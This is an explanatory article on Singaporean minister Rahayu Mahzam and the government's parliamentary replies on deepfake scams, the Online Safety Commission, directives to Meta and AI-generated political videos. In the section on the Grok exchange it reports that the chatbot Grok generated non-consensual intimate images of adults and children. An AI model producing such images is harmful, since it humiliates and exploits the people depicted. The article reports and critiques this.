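# Rahayu Mahzam and the Singapore government's parliamentary answers on deepfake scams and AI-generated fraud

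## Rahayu Mahzam's role and what she has told Parliament herself

Rahayu Mahzam is a Singaporean politician of the governing People's Action Party and a Minister of State, a junior ministerial rank, in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The ministry is responsible for online safety policy and receives many of the questions that members of Parliament ask about deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as government officials, propagandists use them to invent political news, and schoolchildren have made deepfake nudes of classmates. Several office-holders have answered MPs' questions on these subjects. Rahayu herself has spoken mostly about sexual images, children's safety and help for victims of online abuse, and very little about fraud.

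### Her posts

Rahayu has been an MP since September 2015. According to her Parliament of Singapore profile, *Ms Rahayu Mahzam*, she first worked on digital matters as Parliamentary Secretary at the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI), from 15 May 2021 to 12 June 2022. She then spent almost two years as Senior Parliamentary Secretary for law and for health. On 15 May 2024 she returned to MCI as Minister of State, and she holds the same rank at the Ministry of Health. MCI became the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) on 8 July 2024, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024).

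Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's reshuffle of office-holders took effect on 27 July 2026. *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments, and the Renaming of the Ministry* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not list Rahayu among those promoted. Jasmin Lau, who had spoken for MDDI alongside her that March, was promoted to Senior Minister of State. Parliament's undated profile of Rahayu lists both her posts as current, so she appears to have kept them.

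### Who is speaking in a parliamentary reply

An MP who wants an answer from a ministry files a question to its minister and asks for an oral or written reply. The minister, or a more junior office-holder from the same ministry, answers oral questions in the chamber and takes follow-up questions. An oral question that the House doesn't reach in time may become a written one. A written answer counts as the minister's because the minister heads the ministry and answers to Parliament for it. It is not a statement by a Minister of State in the same ministry, who may have had no part in drafting it.

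The Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA) names the person answering in its published replies. MDDI heads its pages "MDDI's Response to PQ" (parliamentary question), even when the MP asked for an oral answer. It used this heading for its replies to Choo Pei Ling on 2 March 2026 about coordinated deepfake campaigns (MDDI, 2026) and to Fadli Fawzi three days later about an AI-generated video on the prime minister's supposed resignation (MDDI, 2026). The heading doesn't show who spoke in the chamber. In May 2024 the ministry had three office-holders below its minister, Josephine Teo, and any of them might have read out a reply. Unless the official record names the speaker, a reply can safely be credited only to the ministry.

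Others issued the replies found on deepfake scams, the impersonation of public figures, labels and watermarks, and none of these replies names Rahayu. K Shanmugam, the Minister for Home Affairs, answered on deepfake calls in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Capabilities to detect and prevent communications of real-time deepfake impersonations* (2026) and gave the reply in the ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*. MDDI (2026) issued the written answer of 5 August 2026 on mandatory labels in the ministry's name, and MCI issued an earlier one on deepfake software in fraud cases.

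Her own words come from debates. The most useful is the Committee of Supply, the yearly debate on each ministry's budget, where MPs raise points in short speeches and the ministry's office-holders respond in turn, each in their own name.

### The Grok exchange

In the 2026 debate, He Ting Ru, an MP from the opposition Workers' Party, raised the case of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Grok had generated intimate images of people without their consent, which spread widely on X. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the regulator under MDDI, was already in talks with the company and said X had stopped Grok from producing such content. He Ting Ru (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI*, asked what the talks had achieved and whether there had been "any punitive actions". The MP added that Grok had entered the top 25 free apps in Singapore's Apple App Store in January,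 after it introduced a "Spicy Mode".

Rahayu replied the same day, 2 March, in her *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (2026). She described a "worrying trend" of users telling Grok to replace the clothes of adults and children in pictures with revealing attire such as bikinis. She told the House that IMDA was engaging X, and that X had taken some measures worldwide. The government would keep watching and work with X to make the platform safer for users in Singapore. She warned that the government would "not hesitate to take designated social media services to task" if they failed to comply with the code for social media.

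That code is one of IMDA's two Codes of Practice for Online Safety. One applies to social media services that IMDA has designated and the other to designated app stores. Both require the companies to minimise users' exposure to harmful content, especially children's, and to report to IMDA every year. When Rahayu spoke, IMDA was still assessing the reports the social media services had submitted in 2025.

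He Ting Ru got a thin answer to the first question and none to the second. Rahayu announced no penalty and did not tell the House whether IMDA had looked for a breach of the code, or found one. Her warning was conditional, and the condition is harder to meet than it may sound. She had explained in an earlier speech, *Speech for the Debate on the President's Address by MOS Rahayu Mahzam* (2025), that the codes make platforms put "systems and processes" in place to reduce the risk of exposure. By that description, a platform breaches the code by having poor safeguards. One vile picture would be evidence of poor safeguards, but probably not enough by itself to establish a breach.

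Rahayu went a little further on chatbots in general, arguing that those embedded in social media carry "unique risks" because users, including children, can access them more easily. She said the government was "studying whether safeguards for AI chatbots are needed". By August, an MP had referred to new voluntary transparency guidelines for chatbots in a question to MDDI.

Rahayu mentioned scams once in the speech, in a passage on adult education. Three MPs had asked about digital literacy, and she pointed them to Digital Skills for Life, a set of IMDA learning resources that teach people to use generative AI safely and to identify "AI risks such as misinformation, scams, and deepfakes". She also mentioned the National Library Board's S.U.R.E. programme (Source, Understand, Research, Evaluate), which encourages people to check how reliable information is. This was the closest she came that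 day to a policy on deepfake fraud, and it relies on the people targeted to spot the fakes.

### What she had said in 2025

Rahayu Mahzam (2025) had already emphasised the user's role a year earlier, on 7 March 2025, in *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2025*. She called the making and spreading of deepfake nude photos "unacceptable" and said that it did real-life damage, but that online harms were "not caused by technology in itself but by bad actors and bad behaviour". She cautioned that regulations "are not fool proof" and that people would always find ways around the bans and age limits that other countries were considering, so citizens also had to protect themselves and their families. She mentioned scams only once, when she said that MDDI regularly polls the public on their awareness of scams and uses the findings to shape its policies on online harm.

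In the speech of 25 September 2025, Rahayu acknowledged that everyone had probably been caught out by "increasingly realistic fake content that is becoming harder to identify", and that the fear of scams keeps some older people offline. She offered them training at the SG Digital Office, a government service that had reached more than 400,000 seniors since 2020, where they learn among other things to recognise suspicious links and offers. This is sound advice against crude phishing messages but less obviously a defence against the realistic fakes she had just described, and she did not connect the two in the speech.

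By March 2026 the emphasis had shifted somewhat towards the companies. Designated app stores had to start checking users' ages at the end of that month, and Rahayu announced a plan to extend the checks to social media services while MDDI studied the effects of bans abroad. She also now treated a product feature, the chatbot inside the social network, as a risk in itself. This differs in tone from blaming only bad actors, though in both years she called for both regulation and personal vigilance.

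Her most detailed account of deepfakes comes from outside Parliament, in a speech on 24 February 2025 at a symposium held by SG Her Empowerment (SHE), a group that helps run a support centre for victims of online harms. In *Opening Remarks by Minister of State for Digital Development and Health*, Rahayu Mahzam (2025) said that anyone could now produce an extremely realistic photo within seconds from a few text prompts. Her examples included fake pornographic images of the singer Taylor Swift and a man in South Korea convicted of making child pornography with an image generator. She cited an estimate that about 95% of non-consensual deepfake pornography features women. She also described a case close to fraud, in which blackmailers had targeted more than 100 recipients across 31 government agencies a few months earlier with deepfake images that showed them in compromising situations.

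Rahayu listed the existing laws, including the Online Criminal Harms Act, which lets the authorities order platforms to restrict users' exposure to criminal activity. She conceded that online harms "remain prevalent despite these efforts" and said that a new law and a dedicated agency were on the way.

### The Online Safety Commission

The new law was the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, or OSRA. Minister Josephine Teo moved the Bill on 5 November 2025 (Teo, 2025, *Second Reading Opening Speech By Minister Josephine Teo On The Online Safety*), and Parliament passed it that month. Rahayu was responsible for explaining to the House the parts that create the commission and define the harms it deals with.

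The Act lists 13 harms. Rahayu Mahzam (2025) went through each in *Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam On The Online Safety*, from harassment, stalking and doxxing (publishing someone's identity information to harass them) to incitement of violence and damage to reputation. Scams are not on the list, but two of the 13 harms cover things scammers do.

"Inauthentic material abuse" covers a digitally manipulated or generated image, video or soundbite that gives a false or misleading picture of a person's words, actions or conduct. The material must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe and likely to cause harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation. Cassandra Lee, an MP, asked whether the maker must intend to mislead. Rahayu Mahzam (2025), in *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam on the Online Safety*, answered that the commission would apply objective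 standards and that the harm could exist without that intent. In that speech she treated the category as another name for deepfakes, although the legal definition also covers convincing edits made without AI and excludes AI fakes too crude to be believed.

"Online impersonation" means pretending to be another person without their consent, in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe the activity is theirs. It does not include parody, satire or commentary that no reasonable person would mistake for the real person.

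A fake video of a business leader recommending an investment could fit either definition, but under both the victim is the person imitated, not the viewer who believed the video and sent money. The commission's main remedy, an order to take content down or restrict an account, would not bring that money back. Neither of Rahayu's speeches on the Bill mentions scams, so she gave no reason for leaving them out. She did explain why the Bill leaves out sexual grooming, which He Ting Ru had wanted to add. Rahayu said that other laws already covered it, that grooming builds up over many messages which may each look harmless, and that a system based on victims' reports cannot help people who do not realise they are victims. Much of this also applies to scams, though that is an inference and she did not make the point herself.

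The procedure she described is meant to be quick. A victim of harassment or stalking first complains to the platform and can turn to the commission if the platform fails to act within 24 hours. Victims of intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse or doxxing can go to the commission directly. The commission does not search for harmful content itself. It needs only "reason to suspect" a harm before it can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of an online group or the platform to act. The government rejected the stricter test of "reasonable grounds to believe" for the sake of speed. Disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to S$20,000 and up to 12 months in prison for individuals, and a fine of up to S$500,000 for companies. If a platform still refuses, the commission can have internet providers block it or app stores remove its app. People who disagree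 with a decision can ask the commission to reconsider it and then appeal to an independent panel.

The commission opened on 29 June 2026. It began with five harms, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026): online harassment, doxxing, online stalking, intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse. The other eight, including impersonation and inauthentic material abuse, are to be "progressively implemented", but the release gave no date for them. Rahayu had defended this order in the debate, arguing that the first five harms were the most common and serious, and that a new agency needed time to build up its guidelines and staff.

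It already covers some deepfakes, because the definitions of intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse include pictures that AI has altered or generated. Rahayu gave MPs the example of someone who uses an app to turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude and posts it without consent. The Grok pictures she described in March 2026 are a less certain case, because they put people in bikinis and her speeches do not make clear whether such pictures count as intimate.

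The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months. According to *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026), doxxing and harassment were the most common subjects, and platforms had resolved more than 90% of the reports referred to them. *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026) reports that the commissioner, Francis Ng, has also had to deal with AI "sextortion", in which the offender threatens to spread sexual images of the victim.

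During the debate, two MPs had asked what would happen to people whose kind of harm would be covered only in a later phase. Rahayu promised that officers would still guide them to the platform, the police or a community group. Until the later categories take effect, a person whose face a scammer has used in a video can expect that guidance from the commission, but the commission will not order the video's removal unless it also amounts to one of the first five harms.

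## Deepfake scams and the impersonation of public figures

The police, not the Online Safety Commission, hold most of the government's powers over deepfakes used in scams. In February 2024 Christopher de Souza, an MP, asked what safeguards the government was introducing against the use of deepfake software in scams and fraud. MCI answered in writing on 5 February that it expected social media platforms to remove scam content as soon as they detected it, and to block likely scams in advance. If they fell short, the government could give them orders under the Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 (OCHA). The ministry added that agencies were developing ways to detect deepfakes, and listed several public campaigns on scams and media literacy.

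According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA) on 1 February 2024* (2024), the power to issue orders about particular content had started four days earlier, but the power to make platforms run preventive systems had not started. The government expected platforms to block deepfake scams in advance, but it could not yet use OCHA to require this.

### How the Online Criminal Harms Act works

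Singapore Statutes Online's *Online Criminal Harms Act 2023* (2023) lets the minister appoint "designated officers" from any ministry or public authority. For content that is already online, these officers can issue five types of order, which the Act calls directions.

| Direction | Who receives it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Communication | The person or company that posted the content | Stop sending it, or anything substantially similar, to people in Singapore |
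| Disabling | An online service | Hide the content from people in Singapore, in some cases with identical copies |
| Account Restriction | An online service | Stop an account from reaching people in Singapore |
| Access Blocking | An internet provider | Block a website or other online location |
| App Removal | An app store | Take the app out of its Singapore store |

The Act sets a lower threshold for scams and malicious cyber activity than for the other offences on its list. For those other offences, an officer must reasonably suspect that someone has committed the offence and that the online activity furthers it. For scams and malicious cyber activity, the officer needs only to suspect, or have reason to believe, that the online activity is "preparatory to, or in furtherance of" the offence, according to the text of section 6 on the legal website LawPlayer. Nobody has to have lost money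 yet, because the government wanted to be able to act before anyone fell for the scam.

Neither test mentions AI, but both cover deepfake images and videos, as the Ministry of Digital Development and Information told the MP Sylvia Lim in *MDDI's Response to PQ on Assessment of AI-generated Deepfake Political Videos* (2026). Official descriptions of the lower test vary. In July 2026 K Shanmugam, the Minister for Home Affairs, told Parliament that the police could act on "reasonable suspicion" that content was preparatory to a scam. His description combines the two thresholds, and the Act requires less than reasonable suspicion for such content.

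OCHA also covers the platforms' own systems. An office within the police, which the Act calls the competent authority, issues codes of practice to the services it considers risky. These codes, which are separate from IMDA's two Codes of Practice for Online Safety, set outcomes and leave the method to the company. If scams persist on a service despite the code, the office can use an Implementation Directive to order the company to adopt a specific measure, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Introduction to OCHA*.

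### From a fake minister to a removal order

A scammer overseas might buy a Facebook advertisement in which a deepfake of a minister recommends an investment, with a link to a website that takes deposits. Meta, Facebook's owner, has the first chance to stop the ad, because its facial recognition system may detect the minister's face. If the ad gets through, someone in Singapore has to realise that it is fake and report it to Facebook or the police. People who believe the ad are the least likely to report it, at least until they try to get their money back.

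A designated police officer then only needs to suspect that the ad is preparation for a scam, and doesn't have to show that the video was made with AI. The officer can send Meta a Disabling Direction for the ad and an Account Restriction Direction for the page behind it, and can tell internet providers to block the website. The officer could also send the scammer a Stop Communication Direction, since the Act applies to people outside Singapore, but a criminal syndicate will presumably ignore it. Meta hides the ad from people in Singapore, though users elsewhere may still see it.

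Meta or the advertiser can ask the officer to reconsider, and then appeal to a tribunal consisting of a District Judge or Magistrate. The direction stays in force in the meantime. If Meta refused to comply, the state could prosecute it, and the competent authority could order internet providers to restrict access to all or part of Facebook. The government seems unlikely to block Facebook over one advertisement, so prosecution is the more believable threat.

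After a takedown, the scammer can try again the same afternoon. A Disabling Direction can extend to identical copies, but a re-edited video on a new page would probably need a new direction. Taking down the ad also doesn't help victims who have already left Facebook for a WhatsApp group. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) describes investment scams in which an ad leads to such a group, where accomplices posing as members vouch for the "mentor" and his stock tips.

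### The directives to Meta

Between June 2024 and June 2025 the police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior office-holders, and were still seeing more. On 24 September 2025 they issued the first Implementation Directive under OCHA. It required Meta to strengthen facial recognition in Singapore and prioritise reports from users there, to reduce scam ads, accounts and pages impersonating "key Government Office Holders". Meta had until 30 September to comply. The maximum fine for not doing so was S$1 million, plus S$100,000 for each day the offence continued after conviction, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025).

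The police chose Facebook because scammers used it more than any other platform for this kind of impersonation. Meta had taken some steps, but Goh Pei Ming, then Minister of State for Home Affairs, said the police had concluded that "more decisive action is required", Reuters reported.

The MP Andre Low asked whether Meta had met the directive's deadline. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Whether Meta Complied with Implementation Directive* (2025), Shanmugam replied on 14 October that the police would assess this once Meta had submitted its documents, due at the end of the month. A day later, another MP, Saktiandi Supaat, asked whether platforms would have to report on impersonation and their response to it. Shanmugam did not answer that part of the question in the ministry's *Steps by the Government to Impose Accountability on Social Media Platforms* (2025), but he said the government would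 work with Meta to protect other influential public figures and might extend the requirements to other platforms.

The police saw fewer Facebook scams that impersonated the listed office-holders, but within months scammers had switched to people the directive didn't cover, as the Ministry of Home Affairs acknowledged in *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second directive, dated 27 January 2026, therefore added the remaining government office-holders to the list by 31 January and, by 28 February, anyone the police judged to be at high risk, including people whose impersonation had led to a police report. Meta also had to extend facial recognition to "notable Facebook users" in Singapore by 30 June. The police have also issued directives against impersonation scams to Apple and Google.

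There is little public evidence that the directives worked. The police reported "a decrease" after the first one without giving a number. They were still assessing Meta's compliance with both directives in early 2026, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Over 9 in 10 pieces of criminal cybercontent taken down were scams*, and they do not appear to have published a conclusion or announced a fine since. In September 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) said that better information sharing had led Meta to act against nearly 3.8 million scam-linked entities, pages and accounts that year. That figure covers scams of every kind on Facebook and Instagram, and it doesn't show how many scams got through.

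The Singapore Police Force warned about Facebook again a month later. Its *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) described ads in which AI-generated officers offered scam victims services to recover their money. AsiaOne's *Police warn of fake scam recovery ads featuring AI-generated officers* (2026) reported a "recent surge" in such ads. Facial recognition may be little use against them if the officers are invented, because there is no real person's face to match.

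Checking who paid for the ad avoids that problem. The police issued three OCHA codes on 17 August 2026, under which Facebook, Instagram and TikTok must check advertisers' identities against government-issued records before running any ad, and must refuse ads they have reason to suspect of furthering a scam. The platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*. The police pointed out that the platforms profit from the ads they publish. Chee (2026) reported in *Social media platforms must verify advertisers' identities under new Singapore code* that Facebook alone accounted for about 18% of all scam cases in 2025.

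### Why nobody knows how many deepfake scams there are

The police do not count deepfake scams. When Desmond Choo asked for the 2023 figure, Shanmugam replied on 2 April 2024 that the police had not been tracking them and that the number of complainants alleging deepfakes was "not high" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams*, 2024). The next day Gerald Giam asked about voice cloning and got the same answer in the chamber from Muhammad Faishal Ibrahim, the Minister of State for Home Affairs. When Giam pressed for the number of reports, Faishal said only that it was "small", according to the transcript in the Leader of the Opposition's *TREND IN NUMBER OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE VOICE-CLONING SCAMS*. De Souza asked again that August, and the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Scams*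 (2024) repeated the position.

Shanmugam first gave reasons on 7 July 2026, in a Ministry of Home Affairs reply to Melvin Yong, who had asked for two years of reports and enforcement actions. He did not repeat that the number was low, but said that identifying AI-generated content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which many investigations don't need and which may be inconclusive.

These are good reasons for not having an exact count, since a detective who can follow the money has little cause to spend laboratory time on the video, and the result wouldn't affect the power to order its removal. They are much weaker reasons for having no figure at all. In 2024 the police knew enough about the complaints to call the number "not high", so they could presumably record each allegation of a deepfake and publish the total as a count of allegations. That count would miss victims who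 never suspected AI and include some videos edited by hand. Forensic checks on a random sample of cases would help with both problems, except where the results were inconclusive. The police could also count the directions they issue against fake videos of public figures without determining how the videos were made.

Without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the measures against Meta reduced deepfake fraud or moved it elsewhere. The closest official statistics sort scams by the story the scammer told and don't show how many used deepfakes. The case numbers below for impersonation of officials come from Sun (2026), *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*, and the other figures come from the police's mid-year brief.

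| Type of scam | Cases, first half of 2025 | Cases, first half of 2026 | Losses, first half of 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation of government officials | 1,772 | 1,363 | S$132.9m | S$90.8m |
| Social media impersonation | 397 | 587 | S$2.2m | S$3.9m |
| Business email compromise | 156 | 262 | S$19.5m | S$57.3m |
| Investment | 2,692 | 2,256 | S$178.9m | S$169.8m |
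| All scams | 19,644 | 16,821 | S$500.2m | S$410.6m |

For the whole of 2025, the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* put official impersonation at 3,363 cases and S$242.9 million.

The police list the Meta directives among the measures behind the fall in the first row, but many of these scams have nothing to do with Facebook ads. In a typical recent case, a caller claims to be from a telecoms company or an insurer and passes the victim to a fake official, who demands a transfer. This doesn't require a deepfake. An investment ad featuring a fake minister would probably be counted in the investment row, where losses barely moved. Business email compromise deserves more attention than it gets here. Losses nearly tripled, and the police include "digital manipulation" among the methods scammers use to pose as suppliers or senior executives, though they don't report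 what share of these scams involve it.

### Live calls and verified channels

A fake official on a live call is harder to stop than a fake advertisement because there is nothing to take down until the call is over. In August 2026, Hazlina Abdul Halim asked what the government was developing to detect deepfakes in real time and whether it would adopt digital signatures or a verified official channel for important communications.

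In his reply of 5 August, published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, Shanmugam pointed to the existing OCHA measures, such as user verification and facial recognition. He did not name any tool that works during a call. Faishal had told Giam in 2024 that the Home Team Science and Technology Agency was developing detectors for video and audio deepfakes, including cloned voices, but Shanmugam did not report on their progress.

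Shanmugam said that all government agencies will use a single recognisable number prefix when they call the public, and that the police were to pilot it later in 2026. MDDI is helping to introduce it. The government is also considering recognisable caller names, like the "gov.sg" sender name on its text messages. He did not address digital signatures. The prefix should help with ordinary phone calls once people know about it, but it does not protect someone who answers a video call in an app. Major banks go further by showing a notification in their own app when they call a customer, so the customer can check the call through a separate channel.

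Shanmugam concluded that "the best defence against scams is a discerning public", much as Rahayu had emphasised digital skills. He advised that officials will never ask anyone to transfer money, give bank log-in details over the phone or install an app from an unofficial store, and that anyone in doubt can ring the ScamShield helpline on 1799. This advice is better than telling people to look for flaws in the video, because they can follow it without being able to tell a real face from a fake one.

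The new code for messaging and conferencing services, issued twelve days after that reply, takes a similar approach. It covers WhatsApp, Telegram, WeChat, Apple's iMessage and FaceTime, and Google's messaging and Meet services, but not Zoom. These services had until 30 September 2026 to stop users from posing as the Singapore government in profile names and pictures. By 31 January 2027 they must also warn users about calls and messages from unknown or suspicious accounts, for example by showing the country where someone created the account. The warning works however good the fake is, though none of these measures detects a false face on camera.

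### The 2026 scams bill

The government introduced the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill on 4 August 2026. Goh, Senior Minister of State for Home Affairs, opened the debate on 8 September. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026) recalled a victim who lost S$4.9 million to scammers impersonating senior officials on several platforms, including WhatsApp, and asked the House to imagine the same method at scale.

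For platforms, the main change is the size and speed of the penalty. The competent authority will be able to fine a company up to S$10 million for each breach of an OCHA code or directive without going to court. The company gets at least seven days to object and can appeal to the Minister for Home Affairs. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *First reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026), the authority can instead order the company to fix the breach, and ignoring that order is a crime with a maximum fine of S$10 million and a further S$300,000 a day.

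The police will also be able to make banks, telecoms companies and online services disable a suspicious account for up to 30 days, extendable once, and hand over information about accounts. In the fake-minister case, they could use this power to freeze the bank account before the first deposit arrives. The bill also makes it a crime to supply an online account for unlawful use. This matters for the new checks on advertisers because some people have verified accounts with Singpass, the national digital identity, and then sold them to scammers.

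The bill will let a computer program issue OCHA directions as well, which several MPs questioned. Goh told them that staff had tested the program alongside human supervision, that people would handle low-confidence cases, and that there would be regular audits. As evidence of accuracy, Goh said that more than 70,000 website-blocking directions in 2026 had led to only six requests for reconsideration. This is only partly reassuring, because scammers rarely appeal and an innocent site owner abroad may not notice a block in Singapore. The figure also covers websites, and it may be harder for a program to tell a scam video from a news report that shows a clip of it. He Ting Ru asked the government to publish performance figures for the program, and Goh promised to consider it.

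Other doubts concerned people caught by mistake. Elysa Chen warned that the measures "must strike the right targets", according to CNA's *Elysa Chen on Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). Abdul Muhaimin Abdul Malik worried about how fast innocent people could get their accounts back, since a frozen account can leave rent unpaid. Goh answered that those affected could apply for money for daily expenses and that details of the appeals would follow before the orders came into use. Jackson Lam asked how the codes deal with AI-generated content. Goh replied that the codes are deliberately neutral about technology, so a platform's duties are the same whether or not a scam uses AI.

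Several MPs also wanted help for people who had already lost money. Giam proposed a statutory compensation scheme, He Ting Ru proposed a restitution fund, and Elysa Chen asked whether fines on platforms could go to victims. Goh said that these ideas fell outside the bill and invited separate questions. On a recovery fund, he said that mixed criminal proceeds are difficult to separate, that the police recover only a small share of losses, and that people might take less care.

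Parliament passed the bill on 9 September. The Parliament of Singapore's *Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* (2026) takes effect on a date the minister sets by notice in the Gazette. The government does not appear to have announced that date by early December. Until the bill takes effect, a court can still fine Meta at most S$1 million for ignoring a directive, plus the daily fine.

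## Fabricated political videos, correction orders and detection tools

A false story about the prime minister can mislead thousands of people without costing them money. Singapore's main law against such stories is the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA), which lets any minister order corrections to false statements of fact. In early 2026, hundreds of AI-generated videos claimed that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was losing power, and MPs asked why the government had not ordered any corrections.

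### The videos about Lawrence Wong

The Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported on the videos on 5 February. The broadcaster CNA then analysed nearly 300 of them over three weeks. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos* reported CNA's findings that more than 30 YouTube channels had uploaded them and that seven in ten of the videos attacked Wong. The videos had drawn millions of views since late 2025, though experts suggested that bots could be responsible.

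Computer-generated voices told the stories in Mandarin. Some claimed that Wong's predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to remove him. Others claimed that competition from a Chinese port was ruining the economy, but Malay Mail (2026) pointed out that Singapore's port handled a record number of containers in 2025. The subtitles used traditional Chinese characters, whereas Singapore uses simplified ones, and the same channels attacked other world leaders. Singaporeans may therefore not have been the main audience.

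Benjamin Ang, a national security researcher, examined the channels with his team. In RSIS's *The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn't* (2026), he said some put rapid voice-overs on old television footage and others showed an influencer talking to the camera, often from the same script. AI tools could produce a 20-minute video for one or two US dollars. Ang thought the makers might want political influence, advertising revenue or a loyal audience to defraud later.

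Many of these videos were not strictly deepfakes. A video in which a narrator claims over stock footage that Wong is finished, for example, doesn't make him appear to say or do anything. MPs and journalists often called such videos deepfakes anyway, but the difference affects which laws apply.

### What a Correction Direction does

MDDI (2024) told the MP Hazel Poa that a minister can issue a Correction Direction only if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister considers an order to be in the public interest.

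Both conditions are broad. Under the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2019), a statement is one of fact if a reasonable person would consider it a representation of fact, and it is false even if it is only partly misleading. It counts as communicated in Singapore if even one user there can see it. The public interest includes national security, public health, elections and public confidence in the government. Videos claiming that the prime minister is being forced out would probably meet the first condition, and a minister could easily make a case for the second.

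A correction order requires the person who posted a statement to show a notice that it is false, with the facts or a link to them. The order does not require that person to remove or edit the post, according to the POFMA Office's *Tabulation of POFMA cases and actions*. When MDDI issued one to the comedian Sammy Obeid, it said readers could compare both versions and "draw their own conclusions" (MDDI, 2025).

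Anyone who ignores an order commits a crime. The Parliament of Singapore's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Bill* (2019) set the maximum penalty at a S$20,000 fine and 12 months in prison for individuals, and a S$500,000 fine for companies. Recipients must ask the minister to vary or cancel an order before they can appeal to the High Court. The court can set the order aside if the statement is true or isn't a statement of fact, if the recipient didn't communicate it, or if compliance is technically impossible. Recipients cannot appeal on the ground that they disagree about the public interest, but they can also seek judicial review, according to the Ministry of Law's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act*.

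An anonymous channel abroad would probably ignore a correction order. In such cases, the government can use POFMA to issue a Targeted Correction Direction to the platform instead. YouTube, for example, would have to show a correction notice to everyone in Singapore who opened the video. The government can also make major platforms send the notice to users they know have already watched it.

Correction orders suit political rumours much better than scams. A rumour does harm by misleading many people, and the government can put its own account in front of them. Leaving the video up also makes it harder for its makers to claim that the state is hiding the truth. A fake investment advertisement does harm when a viewer pays, and a notice beside it would leave the link working. A scam on a private call leaves no public post to correct. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*,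 describes a fake Wong who joined a Zoom call and helped to take US$3.8 million from one person.

Teo (2024), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Second Reading*, similarly assigned falsehoods against the public interest to POFMA and deepfake scams to OCHA. The two categories can overlap. If a channel attracts viewers with political gossip and then sells them a fake investment, the police can use their OCHA powers.

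### Why the ministry ordered no corrections

Workers' Party MP Fadli Fawzi (2026) raised the videos in the budget debate on 2 March, in *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*. He welcomed the ministry's public education but asked why it had not used POFMA against the people behind the videos. He accepted that enforcement alone could not "inoculate society against misinformation". He also wanted long-term programmes, especially for seniors, that teach practical steps such as finding the original footage, and asked whether AI could help flag suspicious content at scale.

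He had also filed a question about a video of 17 January that called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion". He had asked for an oral reply, but MDDI answered in writing on 5 March, so he could not follow up in the chamber. The ministry gave three reasons for not issuing Correction Directions. It said that people living in Singapore would clearly see that the storylines were "entirely made-up", that Lianhe Zaobao and CNA had reported the government's statement, and that YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts the ministry knew of.

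POFMA could have applied despite these reasons. A lie that few people believe can still be a false statement of fact, and a minister can order a correction even after the statement has disappeared. The reasons make more sense as a judgement that an order was not worth issuing. The Ministry of Law, in its guide to the Act, tells ministers to consider proportionality.

YouTube's removals are the strongest of the three, since nobody can watch a deleted video. But YouTube told CNA that it had terminated "the flagged channels", which suggests that the removals depended partly on journalists finding them. MDDI conceded that similar videos and accounts had resurfaced. Deleting a video also doesn't tell people who already watched it that the story was false, which a correction sent through the platform could have done.

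The public statement also helped. Ang had warned in a commentary for RSIS that an English press release may never reach someone who gets their news from Mandarin videos. Coverage in Lianhe Zaobao partly addresses that concern, though it would not reach people who watch YouTube and don't read newspapers.

The claim that the videos were obviously false is the weakest, because the ministry gave no evidence for it, though it has some expert support. Anthony Tung, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, said that most citizens can be discerning about implausible claims, according to NUS Computing's *Fabricating Political Upheaval in Singapore*. Tung also thought such videos particularly engaged audiences with anti-establishment leanings, who may be readier to believe them. In 2024 Teo had warned MPs against assuming that people would see through such fakes. She said many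 MPs would find it incredible that the prime minister was giving investment advice on social media, yet they had all met residents who fell for such scams.

The ministry could have made better arguments. A formal correction might have publicised videos that few Singaporeans had seen, and their makers could probably have replaced them faster than officials could draft orders.

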